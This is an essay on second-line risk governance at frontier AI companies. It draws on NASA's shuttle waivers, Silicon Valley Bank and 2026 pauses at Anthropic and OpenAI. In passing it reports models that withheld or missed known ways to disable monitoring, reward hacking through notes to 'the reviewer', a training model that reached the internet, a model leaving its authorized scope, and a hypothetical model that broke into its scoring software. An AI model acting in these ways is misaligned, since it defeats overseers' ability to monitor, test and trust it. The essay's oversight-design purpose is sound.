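This is a useful check, because few human reviewers could search a company's messages in an afternoon, let alone in 24 minutes. A risk function with four employees could use such a tool on every report. Models can also help with close reading. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. At first thezvi found this reassuring, but Claude Opus, which he was using to edit his commentary, pointed out that the company therefore still had worse weaknesses than the ones METR had found.

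The team under review usually decides what an AI reviewer sees, how its task is phrased, and whether to run it again if the answer is unwelcome. The risk staff should control all three and keep a record of every run. Effective challenge also requires the standing to insist on an answer or take an objection to the board. A model lacks that standing, so a person has to adopt its criticism and defend it. A model from the same family as the one under review may also share its blind spots, or its misalignment if it has any. Using another company's model would reduce this problem but give a competitor's system access to confidential records.

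According to the August report, Anthropic knows of simple ways to disable its monitoring that Mythos 5, Model 2 and earlier models did not mention when asked to guess the system's most important weaknesses. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a model will exploit them, but it is a reason for caution about using the same models to find weaknesses, because they either missed the most important ones or did not disclose them. Before relying on an AI reviewer, the risk staff could plant 20 faults in a copy of a report and its records and count how many the model finds. The faults could include a route with no filter and a formula that divides by the wrong number.

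## Handling exceptions, breaches and release disputes

Sooner or later a team will be unable to follow one of these rules. For example, the outside testers might lose two weeks to a network fault, or a large customer might need a connection that the filter doesn't cover yet. The company needs a way to permit this openly, because otherwise the team may depart from the rule anyway and leave no record. An exception is written, time-limited permission to depart from a standard or objective. A breach is a departure without permission, or a measurement past a limit.

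### How the space shuttle's waivers piled up

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

NASA kept a list of 5,396 hazards on the shuttle, of which 4,222 concerned failures that would destroy the vehicle and its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of these 4,222 (about 77%). A waiver meant NASA could not redesign or replace the part and would fly with it anyway, which may be reasonable for any one part. But more than 36% of the waivers, over 1,160, had gone ten years without review. A 1988 review had already found that NASA had few consistent criteria for approving waivers, and that the written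 justifications leaned toward proving the design safe.

Foam strikes were a less formal exception. Over 22 years, managers came to treat them as a maintenance problem. Two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of foam hit one of the booster rockets. At the review before the next flight, managers restated their earlier assessments of foam loss, and at the review before Columbia's flight nobody mentioned the strike. One of the main databases included only the strikes that managers had declared anomalies, which hid the trend.

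Past success made each decision easier. The shuttle had flown 87 times in a row without losing a crew, but by the 3/n rule for events that haven't happened yet, the chance of disaster could still have been about 3% per flight.

The board found that NASA had also reversed the burden of proof. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the damaged area. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the crew was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it.

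The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended creating an independent technical authority responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. The managers who had to meet the budget and schedule would no longer be able to waive requirements for themselves. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, in a FlightGlobal article by Warwick.

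The board used the US Navy as its model. Managers in the Navy's submarine safety program can't change a requirement without approval from both the organization that owns the requirements and the one that checks compliance, and they receive few waivers. The Navy's nuclear program also keeps the owners of technical requirements separate from program managers, and had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. This is encouraging, but the board picked programs with good records, so the comparison leaves out any organization that had an independent authority and failed anyway.

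NASA had tried a weaker version before. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a commission called for a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and safety staff still depended on the programs they oversaw for funding. After Columbia, NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center to provide independent testing, analysis and review, according to its implementation plan. The shuttle flew again in July 2005, shed a large piece of foam on that flight too, and then flew until 2011 without losing another crew. Those 22 flights are too few to show that independent review prevented another loss, especially as NASA also changed the tank and began inspecting the heat shield in orbit.

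### Granting an exception

An AI company can put its risk staff in charge of exceptions as well as rules. The head of product or research applies to them in writing before the team departs from a rule. The application explains why the team can't comply, how much risk the departure adds, and what the team will do instead. The substitute control has to act on the same path to harm as the rule, so extra staff training can't replace tests of a filter.

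The head of risk may grant an exception if the company's total risk, including every other open exception, stays within the board's tolerance. If an exception would exceed that tolerance, only the board's risk committee may grant it, because the board set the limit. The chief executive may ask for an exception but not grant it. A fair objection is that this makes the head of risk partly responsible for the consequences, but the alternative is to give the power to someone who has to meet a launch date, which worked badly at NASA.

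Here is one entry for the hospital example, with invented details. The product objective requires 600 clean attack campaigns, and the team has completed 400.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 14, granted March 3 |
| Rule | 600 clean campaigns before release, to show that the controls stop at least 99.5% of attempts |
| Departure | Release after 400 clean campaigns |
| Requested by | Head of product |
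| Reason | A network fault cost the outside testers two weeks |
| What the evidence supports | A miss rate below 0.75%, with 95% confidence |
| Risk without a substitute | Up to 0.0075 extra attacks per year; the plan allows 0.005 |
| Substitute control | Sale only to identity-checked customers, which should cut serious attempts from 200 a year to 100 or fewer |
| Risk with the substitute | Up to 0.00375 extra attacks per year |
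| Check on the substitute | Risk staff review attempts every week |
| Granted by | Head of risk |
| Dissent | One risk officer doubts that identity checks will halve the attempts |
| Expiry | March 31, or the next model version if that comes first; sales stop unless the team has finished the other 200 campaigns |

The expiry terms matter most. When an exception expires, the rule should apply again automatically, because the Space Shuttle's waivers lasted mainly through inattention. A research exception should also end when the model enters a new phase of training, since the evidence for it came from an earlier version of the model. The head of risk can renew an exception once. After that, either the team has to comply or the company has to acknowledge that it wants a different rule.

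The combined risk from small exceptions is visible only if somebody adds them up. Suppose ten teams each get permission to send 0.2% of traffic past a filter that misses 1% of what it checks. One exception raises the expected number of attacks from 0.01 to about 0.012 per year, which looks tolerable. All ten together raise it to about 0.03, the same level as with the forgotten route in the previous section. The board should therefore see the total added risk every quarter, along with the number of open exceptions, their ages and how often the head of risk has renewed them.

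Sorting exceptions by rule also helps. If five teams need exceptions to the same rule in one quarter, the rule is probably wrong. If nobody ever requests an exception, teams may have stopped bothering to ask.

Wrongly dismissing an alarm can have the same effect as granting a waiver, but without an application or an expiry date. Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company should count dismissed alarms along with formal exceptions, and have a second person recheck a sample of the dismissals.

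### What to do after a breach

A model in training can complete 18 of the hundred break-ins on Monday and 24 on Thursday, so a committee that meets monthly would be judging an outdated version. The proposed time limits below run from the first credible report, and the first two steps overlap.

| Step | Training run or internal test | Product on sale | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the breach is real | 4 hours | 24 hours | Risk staff, with an engineer from the team |
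| Contain it | 1 hour, before confirmation if necessary | 4 hours | The team; any risk officer can order it |
| Escalate | Same day | 24 hours | Head of risk, to the chief executive and a named director |
| Decide what happens next | 2 days | 5 working days | Chief executive, or the board's risk committee if the breach exceeds the tolerance |
| Correct the fault | Before the run resumes | By a date set in the decision | The team; risk staff accept the fix |
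| Revise the standard if needed | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Risk staff, with the usual approval |

Staff should stop a run when they suspect a breach, before they have confirmed it, because a false alarm wastes a few hours of computing, whereas a real breach can get worse while people discuss it. If nobody decides in time, the run stays stopped. Stopping should also be easier than restarting, so one risk officer can stop a run alone, but restarting it requires both the head of research and the risk staff.

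A formal right to stop work does little good if employees are afraid to use it. NASA told the Columbia investigators that any employee could halt an operation at the first sign of trouble, but the investigators found that this was not true in practice. Regular stop drills help because they make stopping a run routine.

A company can undo a few days of training if it has kept an earlier copy of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic went back three days in the training of Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, earning rewards without doing the task. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Staff resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned the behavior, and changed the training environments. Going back loses about a day's work if a team tests daily, but it might lose a month's if the team tests monthly, which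 gives the team a strong motive to explain the problem away.

Revising the standard is a separate step, and comes last, so that the people waiting to restart can't rewrite the rule that stopped them.

### How Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumption

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology and life science companies, failed on March 10, 2023. It had invested customers' deposits in long-term securities, which lose value when interest rates rise. In the letter introducing its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" and criticized its own supervisors.

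The bank measured this risk partly by its economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of what it owns minus the present value of what it owes, recalculated for a change in interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the bank had broken its limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank dealt with the breach by assuming that customers would keep their deposits there for longer.

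A simplified example shows why this worked. Suppose a bank holds $100 billion of bonds, and a rise of one percentage point in interest rates cuts their value by 6%, or $6 billion. The same rise also lowers the present value of the deposits the bank will have to repay. If the bank assumes customers will keep their money there for about two years, this saves it about $2 billion, for a net loss of $4 billion. If it assumes four years, the saving is $4 billion and the net loss is $2 billion. Changing the assumption halves the bank's reported risk without any change in its bonds or customers.

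A consultant's study and the bank's own analysis gave the assumption some support. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* found this support weak because the bank had unusual customers and lacked historical data, and because interest rates were rising rapidly, which tends to make deposits leave sooner. The bank had also begun removing hedges that protected it against rising rates.

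It did something similar in October 2022. A stress test at the end of August had shown it about $18 billion short of the cash it would need in a 30-day crisis. Managers changed two assumptions. One change lowered the requirement by about $8 billion and the other by about $5 billion. The reviewers couldn't establish what the managers intended, but they wrote that changing assumptions is not an appropriate way to get back within a limit.

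The board's risk committee received reports of the EVE breaches, though the reviewers found no evidence that the full board did. A late 2021 report cited in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* shows that the supervisors also knew about them. But the bank's policy didn't specify what reports a prolonged breach required, and a limit doesn't restrain risk-taking if a bank can exceed it for years without consequence. A better policy would automatically escalate any unresolved breach, for example to the full board after 30 days.

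A company can also stop publishing an unfavorable measure. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* reports that the bank left EVE out of its last annual report, published two weeks before it collapsed, without explanation.

For much of this period, the bank had no chief risk officer. Laura Izurieta stopped doing the job in April 2022 and her successor, Kim Olson, started in December, according to Insurance Journal's *SVB’s Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus in Fed Probe* (2023). In between, a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new, ran the function. The vacancy can't explain breaches that started in 2017, though it began in the month the bank changed its deposit assumption, which suggests a possible link between those two events. The bank had concluded that Izurieta lacked the experience for a bank of its size, and the Federal Reserve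 found that the bank had no adequate second line to challenge its interest-rate assumptions.

An AI company should name a deputy who takes over the head of risk's full powers on the day the post falls vacant. Only the board should be able to loosen a limit until it has approved a successor. Without these rules, limits would be easiest to loosen while the post is vacant, because nobody would be responsible for defending them.

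### Telling a justified revision from a convenient one

A company sometimes has good reason to loosen a rule, even under pressure. A test may turn out to be broken, or a threshold may rest on an estimate that new evidence contradicts. These questions help to separate such cases from the bank's:

- Did anyone propose the change before the result or deadline that it affects?
- What new fact supports it, and would the same people have accepted that fact if it had raised the reported risk?
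- What has become safer in the world, as opposed to in the calculation?
- Has someone who gains nothing from the change approved it?
- Will the company go on reporting the old measure for a while, next to the new one?
- What would make the company change back?

Silicon Valley Bank does badly on most of these. It adopted its new assumption after years of breaches, when doing so brought relief, and the change did not make the bank safer.

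A harder case arose in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It argued that a careful developer shouldn't have to pause alone.

This is a serious argument, and a company that no longer expects to keep a promise should say so before the promise falls due. Anthropic does not appear to have dropped its pledge in order to release a particular model, and it published its reasons for dropping it.

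The argument against the change is that the pledge mattered only when a pause would hurt the company, and strong competitors are the main reason it would. Anthropic has therefore removed the promise from the circumstances in which it was needed. Stelling and colleagues also expect a safety framework to include a commitment to pause. A pledge helps people inside the company too. A risk officer who wanted to delay a launch could once point to the policy, but now she may have to win an argument about what a competitor will do.

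Judged by the questions above, Anthropic does well on timing and openness, less well on new facts, since competition between developers was no surprise in 2026, and worst on what has become safer. Outsiders learn more from its regular risk reports, but a report doesn't stop a launch. The revision seems honest, but it weakened the protection. Outsiders can at least see that it did, whereas Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

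The law may encourage more revisions of this kind. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. The threat of fines gives developers a reason to keep their commitments, but also to word them more vaguely.

### The stops of 2026

AI companies stopped work several times in 2026. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's post of August 31. In April the company froze all changes to its main training environments for roughly a month because it was producing new environments faster than its staff could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after fixing them.

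After the summer's security incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It restarted the internal evaluations after moving high-risk tests to stronger isolation and installing a system that blocks escape attempts in real time. It resumed external evaluations after setting practices for outside partners, such as checking before every run that the test environment is sealed. By the end of August, most training in the paused environments had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review.

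These were real restart conditions, which is more than many companies would publish. But the post doesn't name the person or committee that ordered the pauses, or give a measured level of risk that triggered them, so an outsider can't tell whether the decision came from the second line or from the research leaders themselves. The pauses were also much narrower than the old pledge, which covered any training or deployment of a dangerous model.

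OpenAI's 11-day stop in September had a clear trigger, because a model in training had reached the internet when it was supposed to be isolated. A failure of that kind needs no numerical threshold. The same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Reliability does need a numerical threshold, because a model that leaves its scope once in 50 tasks is a very different product from one that does so once in 50,000. The right decision also depends on what the model did outside its scope.

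Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones avoids some of these problems. The wait applies whatever the tests show, so it doesn't depend on someone being willing to order a pause. Its weakness is that no work has to be done during the 14 days. A fixed wait is most useful if the risk staff have a list of tests to finish before it ends.

For any stop, a company could publish a short record of what triggered it, who ordered it, who may end it and on what conditions. This would reveal very little to attackers or competitors.

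### A dispute two days before a release

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the product head plans to release the coding model on Friday. The model completed 31 of the hundred break-ins, and 600 clean campaigns support the claim that its controls stop at least 99.5% of attempts. On Monday a researcher adds a new planning tool to the company's list, so the standard requires another run. The result arrives on Wednesday morning and shows that the model completed 42 break-ins.

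A score of 40 or more requires controls that stop 99.9% of attempts, and the team can't show by Friday that its controls do this. The head of risk objects, and the release goes on hold.

The product head reads the logs and finds that in three of the 42 successes, the model broke into the scoring software instead of the target. The standard counts cheating as failure, so the official score is 39, just inside the range the controls cover. He says, correctly, that the team has met its objective. The head of risk replies that breaking into the scoring software is hacking too, and that one tool has added at least eight break-ins in a week.

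She shouldn't try to change the scoring rule that afternoon so that cheating counts as success. Her proposal would fail the same questions as a product team's, because it would come after the result and from the person who wants a different one. She has to accept 39 as a valid score, but she can still argue that the release is too risky, which is what her right to escalate is for.

On Wednesday evening the product head and the head of risk each write a page for the chief executive. They agree on 200 serious attempts a year and a miss rate of 0.5%, but disagree about uplift. The product head uses the figure for scores of 20 to 39, and the head of risk uses the figure for scores of 40 and above.

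| Option | Extra attacks per year, product head's estimate | Extra attacks per year, head of risk's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone on Friday | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Release only to identity-checked customers, with about 20 serious attempts a year | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Wait for stronger controls | None until release | None until release |

The board's limit is 0.01. A full release would be within that limit on one estimate and five times over it on the other, and nobody can determine by Friday which estimate is right. The limited release would be within the limit on both estimates, provided that the identity checks reduce attempts to 20.

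On Thursday the chief executive chooses the limited release for four weeks. The product head loses some early sales but keeps the release date for his largest customers. The risk staff monitor the number of attempts while the safety team works on the controls. The chief executive writes down the reasons, and the head of risk sends the board both pages because her assessment differed significantly from the product head's.

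If the chief executive had chosen the full release, the head of risk could have taken the dispute to the board's risk committee, and the hold would have stayed in place until the committee decided. If the committee had also ruled against her, the release would have gone ahead with her objection on file.

The following week the risk staff propose a change to the scoring rule. A score within five tasks of a boundary, counted with or without cheating, would trigger the stricter requirement. They rescore the last four models under the current and proposed rules to see what would have changed. The product head has two weeks to comment, and no release depends on the decision.

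## Judging whether the function works

Suppose the head of risk tells the board in her annual report that her staff wrote 40 standards, trained 900 employees and reviewed 30 releases. The directors learn that the risk staff were busy, but not whether a hospital is any less likely to lose the use of its computers.

A second-line function works if residual risk falls, people find problems sooner, and whoever decides on a release has better information than before. A company can raise every count in its annual report without achieving any of this. For example, vetting users and paying people to attack its biological-weapons filters would have looked good in an annual report from Anthropic, but the company was doing both while the filters were missing from its contractors' platforms.

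A risk function's results are harder to measure than its activity. A year without incidents proves little about rare harms. The number of problems found is also ambiguous, because a rise from 12 to 25 could mean that the systems got worse or that teams searched more effectively.

Comparing two independent searches helps to estimate how many weaknesses the risk staff have missed. Say the staff list 20 weaknesses in the company's monitoring, and an outside tester who hasn't seen the list finds 12, of which 6 are on it. The staff had already found half of what the tester found, so they have probably found about half of everything. That puts the total at around 40, of which about 14 are still unknown to both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate tends to be too low, since some weaknesses are hard for everybody to find. But if 10 of the next tester's 12 are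 already on the list, the risk staff have probably improved.

### Evidence from banks

The best evidence that a strong risk function lowers risk comes from US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) scored these companies on the strength and independence of their risk functions. A 2010 version of the study used hand-collected data on the 74 largest listed ones. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk (the risk of rare, very large losses), fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score was also followed by lower tail risk and a higher return on assets.

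The risk officer's reporting line also seems to matter. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) covers up to 372 US banks in the crisis of 2007–2008. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board, not to the chief executive, had significantly smaller losses for shareholders and a higher return on equity. Standard governance measures, such as the size and independence of the board, mostly had either no significant relationship with performance or a negative one.

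This finding is slight evidence against having the head of risk report to the chief executive day to day, even with free access to the board. But it concerns shareholders' returns, and a bank can protect its shareholders while other people bear the losses. The gap between shareholders' losses and other people's is larger for an AI company, because harm to the hospital's patients doesn't appear in the AI company's accounts. The size of the effects wouldn't carry over either, since a point on an index of bank organization has no equivalent at an AI company.

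Careful banks may also be more likely to set up strong risk functions. Suppose 50 of 100 banks are careful and each have a 2% chance of failing, the other 50 are careless and each have a 10% chance, and a risk function changes neither figure. If 40 careful banks and 10 careless ones set up strong functions, the expected failure rate is 3.6% for those 50 banks and 8.4% for the rest. The function would appear to cut failures by more than half, only because more of the banks that have one are careful.

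In the 2010 version of their study, which followed banks from 2000 to 2008, Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out other explanations for the link between stronger risk functions and lower risk. They controlled for size, profitability, governance and the chief executive's pay incentives, and in effect compared each bank with itself over time, so a lasting culture of caution can't explain the link. The link also held when they allowed for the possibility that risk influences the choice of risk controls. Such a study could still be misleading if a new chief executive strengthens the risk function and sells risky assets in the same year. It could also understate the benefit, because a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger risk officer first.

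*Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, examined the heightened standards that companies adopted after regulators intervened. Companies whose boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite performed significantly better, and the practices were strongly associated with tail risk. Pressure from regulators makes it less likely that only careful companies adopted the practices. However, regulators often press hardest after a crisis, when many banks would have improved anyway. Studies that find no effect are also harder to publish, so the published results probably make risk functions look somewhat better than they are.

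None of this tests the three lines model as a whole. In his 2022 review, Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model helps organizations reach their risk objectives. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, but that is not the same as meeting risk objectives. There is slightly more evidence on internal audit. A survey of the heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units, though their perceptions are weak evidence of the risk itself.

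Schuett suggests that evidence on whether the model works is limited partly because it is hard to run a randomized trial on a company's structure, and because companies implement the model so differently that comparisons are difficult. He also notes that the model did not prevent past scandals, though the companies involved may have implemented it badly. The bank studies make it fairly likely that a strong, independent second line is worth having in a bank, but the case for one in an AI company rests mainly on analogy.

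### Criticisms of the three lines

*The three lines of defence*, an editorial on Risk.net, reports that senior risk managers at a London conference called the model "perfect" and "hugely flawed", and that sometimes the same person said both. Most of the objections concern how the lines work in practice, and several are more serious at an AI company than at a bank.

One objection is that responsibility disappears when it is shared. Schuett quotes the line "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The usual reply is to name one owner for each risk, as the model requires, and to make everyone else answerable for a specific task. A director can test whether this has worked by separately asking the heads of product, risk and safety who would answer for a breach. Their answers are most likely to differ for AI models used only inside the company, because those models have no head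 of product.

Extra checks can also make each checker careless. If three independent checks each miss 10% of faults, only 0.1% get past all of them. If each checker relaxes because of the other two and misses half, 12.5% get through, which is more than the 10% that one careful check would miss. The company can correct this by planting faults and telling each group its own miss rate. False security is more dangerous at an AI company than at a bank, because a bank has a regular record of losses that exposes poor checks and an AI company does not.

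The function's checks can also delay releases. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so a two-week check takes up about an eighth of the cycle. Schuett replies, in his later work on internal audit, that a delay can be in the developer's own interest. He gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not very convincing, because investors who punish a wrong answer in a demonstration might not punish a release that slightly raises the risk to hospitals. A better reply is that the company can reserve full checks for severe risks and start them during training. Some delay will remain, and the company has to decide that the checks are worth it.

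The hardest problem to fix is that second-line staff see only what the first line shows them. Standing access to logs and models helps less than it would at a bank, where the other party to every trade also has a record of it. At an AI company, a technique that doubles a model's score may be written down only in one researcher's notes, so a risk officer with every permission in the mandate may still not know what to ask for.

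Managers can capture the risk staff without giving an order. The Risk.net editorial compares the first line's influence to gravity, which can turn risk managers into "pushovers", though it warns that staff who keep too far away stop being useful. The board can partly protect against capture by controlling the head of risk's pay and dismissal. At an AI company this influence may be stronger, because the risk staff often own shares and may have worked closely with the people they review. But many of them took the job because they worry about AI, and they can find work elsewhere, so they may be harder to intimidate than the average bank employee.

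The last common criticism is that second-line staff lack the skill to challenge experts. The obvious remedies are to hire specialists and rotate researchers through the function, but both are harder in AI, where the skill is scarce and quickly goes out of date. Lack of skill also worsens the information problem, because staff who don't know that a better tool might exist won't look for one.

One proposal would add supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, and another would have five lines in total. Schuett cites the argument that adding lines would over-complicate the model, and he considers the existing criticisms of the model serious but not fatal. He seems right at least about the extra lines, because a fourth line that relies on the first three for its information would share their blind spots. The Risk.net editorial says that regulators who enforce the model too literally encourage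 companies to focus on "style rather than substance".

### Signs a director could check

A board member with a few hours per quarter can't judge whether a break-in test was hard enough, but she can ask for a small set of figures that are difficult to produce unless the function is doing something useful. The figures below are a proposal, and people could game each of them.

| Sign | Figure to ask for | How people could game it | Safeguard |
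|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by challenge | Share of written objections after which a team changed a test, a control or a release | Risk staff raise trivial objections, or teams add an obvious flaw so that they can concede it | The director picks five cases at random and reads them |
| Age of open exceptions | Days since the team first departed from the rule | Close an exception and reopen it under a new number, or loosen the rule | Count from the first departure, and list loosened rules next to the exceptions |
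| Incidents on measured paths | Share of incidents that followed a path to harm for which the company already had an indicator | Define the paths so broadly that every incident fits one | Fix the list in advance, and ask whether the indicator had moved |
| Predicted and observed rates | Share of forecasts that events proved too optimistic | Forecast ranges so wide that they can't be wrong | Report the width of the ranges as well |
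| Time to discovery | Days from the start of a fault to the first report, and who reported it | Date the fault from its discovery | Take the start date from system logs |

The first figure has no ideal value. If the risk staff raised 40 objections and changed nothing, either the teams had prepared very well or nobody listens to the risk staff. If they changed 38 decisions, the teams may be submitting poor work and leaving the second line to correct it. The director learns more from the five cases than from the percentage. One case in which the risk staff delayed something the chief executive wanted is better evidence of independence than 20 spreadsheet corrections.

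If few incidents follow the paths that the company measures, this suggests that it is measuring the wrong things. A high share is a better sign only if the indicators gave some warning. If 9 of 12 incidents followed a measured path but the indicator was normal each time, the risk staff should replace the indicator.

Forecasts allow a more exact check. Suppose the teams make 20 forecasts a year, such as "the filter will miss less than 2% of planted requests", each with 95% confidence. If that confidence is accurate, about one forecast a year should be wrong. If the forecasts are also independent, four or more would be wrong in fewer than 2% of years, so a director who sees four has good reason to think the teams are too confident. A director can do this check without knowing machine learning, but it doesn't cover risks that nobody made a forecast about.

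Most of the other figures will be too small for fine comparisons. A company with six incidents in a year can't learn much if the number on measured paths changes from four to five, so the trend over several years and the individual cases matter more. The board should also not tie anyone's bonus to these figures, because an exceptions register becomes much less informative once someone loses money when it gets longer.

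### How internal audit would test the risk staff

The chief risk officer compiles most of these figures, which describe her own department, so the board needs someone else to check them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, gives that job to internal audit, whose head tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how high the risk is. None of the leading developers appeared to have an internal audit function when he wrote.

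Schuett's auditors would examine how a company chooses which dangerous abilities to test for, and compare its choices with other developers'. They would try to predict later test results from earlier ones, to learn how well the results carry over to new conditions. They would also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to learn whether the company follows its safety framework or merely ticks boxes. He suggests they could also challenge biased interpretations of results. In a company with a working second line, that is the risk staff's job, and it would be better for auditors to check whether they did it.

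Auditors of the second line could start with the 30 test results that the risk staff accepted during the year. They pick 10 at random and trace each one from the board's tolerance, through the required level of protection and the test logs, to the release decision. If the risk staff wrongly accepted three of the 30, the sample has about a 72% chance of including at least one of those three. The auditors can also search the logs for departures from a rule that have no matching exception.

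A more direct test is to submit a faulty result. The auditors could tell one director, then file a break-in score based on one attempt per task instead of ten and see whether the risk staff reject it. The auditors would have to withdraw the score before anyone used it for a real decision. Risk staff may resent the trick, but a good function would probably pass, and the board would learn more from the result than from another interview.

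Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model itself, of surrounding systems such as access controls and monitoring, and of the governance of release decisions. Model audits give the most direct view of dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and their findings go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but they can miss technical failures entirely. For example, the credit agency Equifax had documented policies before its 2017 breach but had not patched known weaknesses. For testing a second line, system audits seem the most useful complement to governance audits, because an auditor can show that the risk staff's list of routes is incomplete by sending a harmless test message through a forgotten one.

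The choice between outside and in-house auditors depends partly on secrecy. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company would have to share sensitive material with it, and the firm would know less about the systems. In-house auditors can see more, but outsiders may doubt that they judge their own company impartially. Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house head of audit who brings in specialists for particular reviews. The rule against judging one's own work also applies to an auditor who has come from a safety team.

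Auditors who can read only policies and organization charts learn what the company intends. With procedures and system documents, they can judge whether a control is sensibly designed, but they need interviews, incident records and often technical logs to find out whether it works. Gomez and colleagues propose sealed workrooms, time limits and monitored sessions for access to the most sensitive material. If the company still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance, and explain why.

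Annual audits are standard for high-risk areas in most industries. But with a major release every 110 days, three models could go on sale between audits. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews for governance, automated checks for systems that change quickly, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks after an unexpected event. Auditing everything quarterly would probably take up too much of the audited safety staff's time.

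Internal audit has the same human weaknesses as the second line. Schuett warns that senior managers can influence auditors informally, that teams may resist them, and that very few people know both auditing and AI. But employees may trust auditors with a concern because auditors don't answer to management. Schuett recommends that auditors take such concerns to the board. That would help a researcher who knows about an undisclosed tool but whose manager doesn't want to report it.

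### Outside assessors and OpenAI's pilot

Outside assessors are harder for managers to capture, but they see only what their agreement with the company allows. METR did its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. In a pilot that summer, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary.

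In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On November 16, 2026, the company signed agreements with four organizations for a first phase. The table draws on press reports and on the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI approves which employees it may interview |
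| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire's work is closer to technical support than to an independent check, since it is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. The other three could produce findings that OpenAI would rather not hear. Apollo, for example, will have six people working inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable.

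Many safety researchers say that the access falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also often approve the members of the assessors' teams. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the program as a retreat. They may hold a grudge, but they have seen how the company works with outsiders.

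OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company also has good reason to be cautious, because an assessor could carry secrets to a rival. Even so, the critics are right about the promise, because an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and read none of their messages would have trouble doing her job.

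Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This lets readers see that something is missing and prevents rumors from being published as fact. The approved list is more harmful, because assessors may never learn whom they needed to interview. OpenAI could fix much of this problem by letting assessors choose ten people at random from a staff list.

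thezvi raises a different objection, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company described third-party assessments as evaluations of models that confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. On that definition the risk function isn't part of the subject. OpenAI could do well in all four assessments while its teams worked under exceptions that had expired months earlier.

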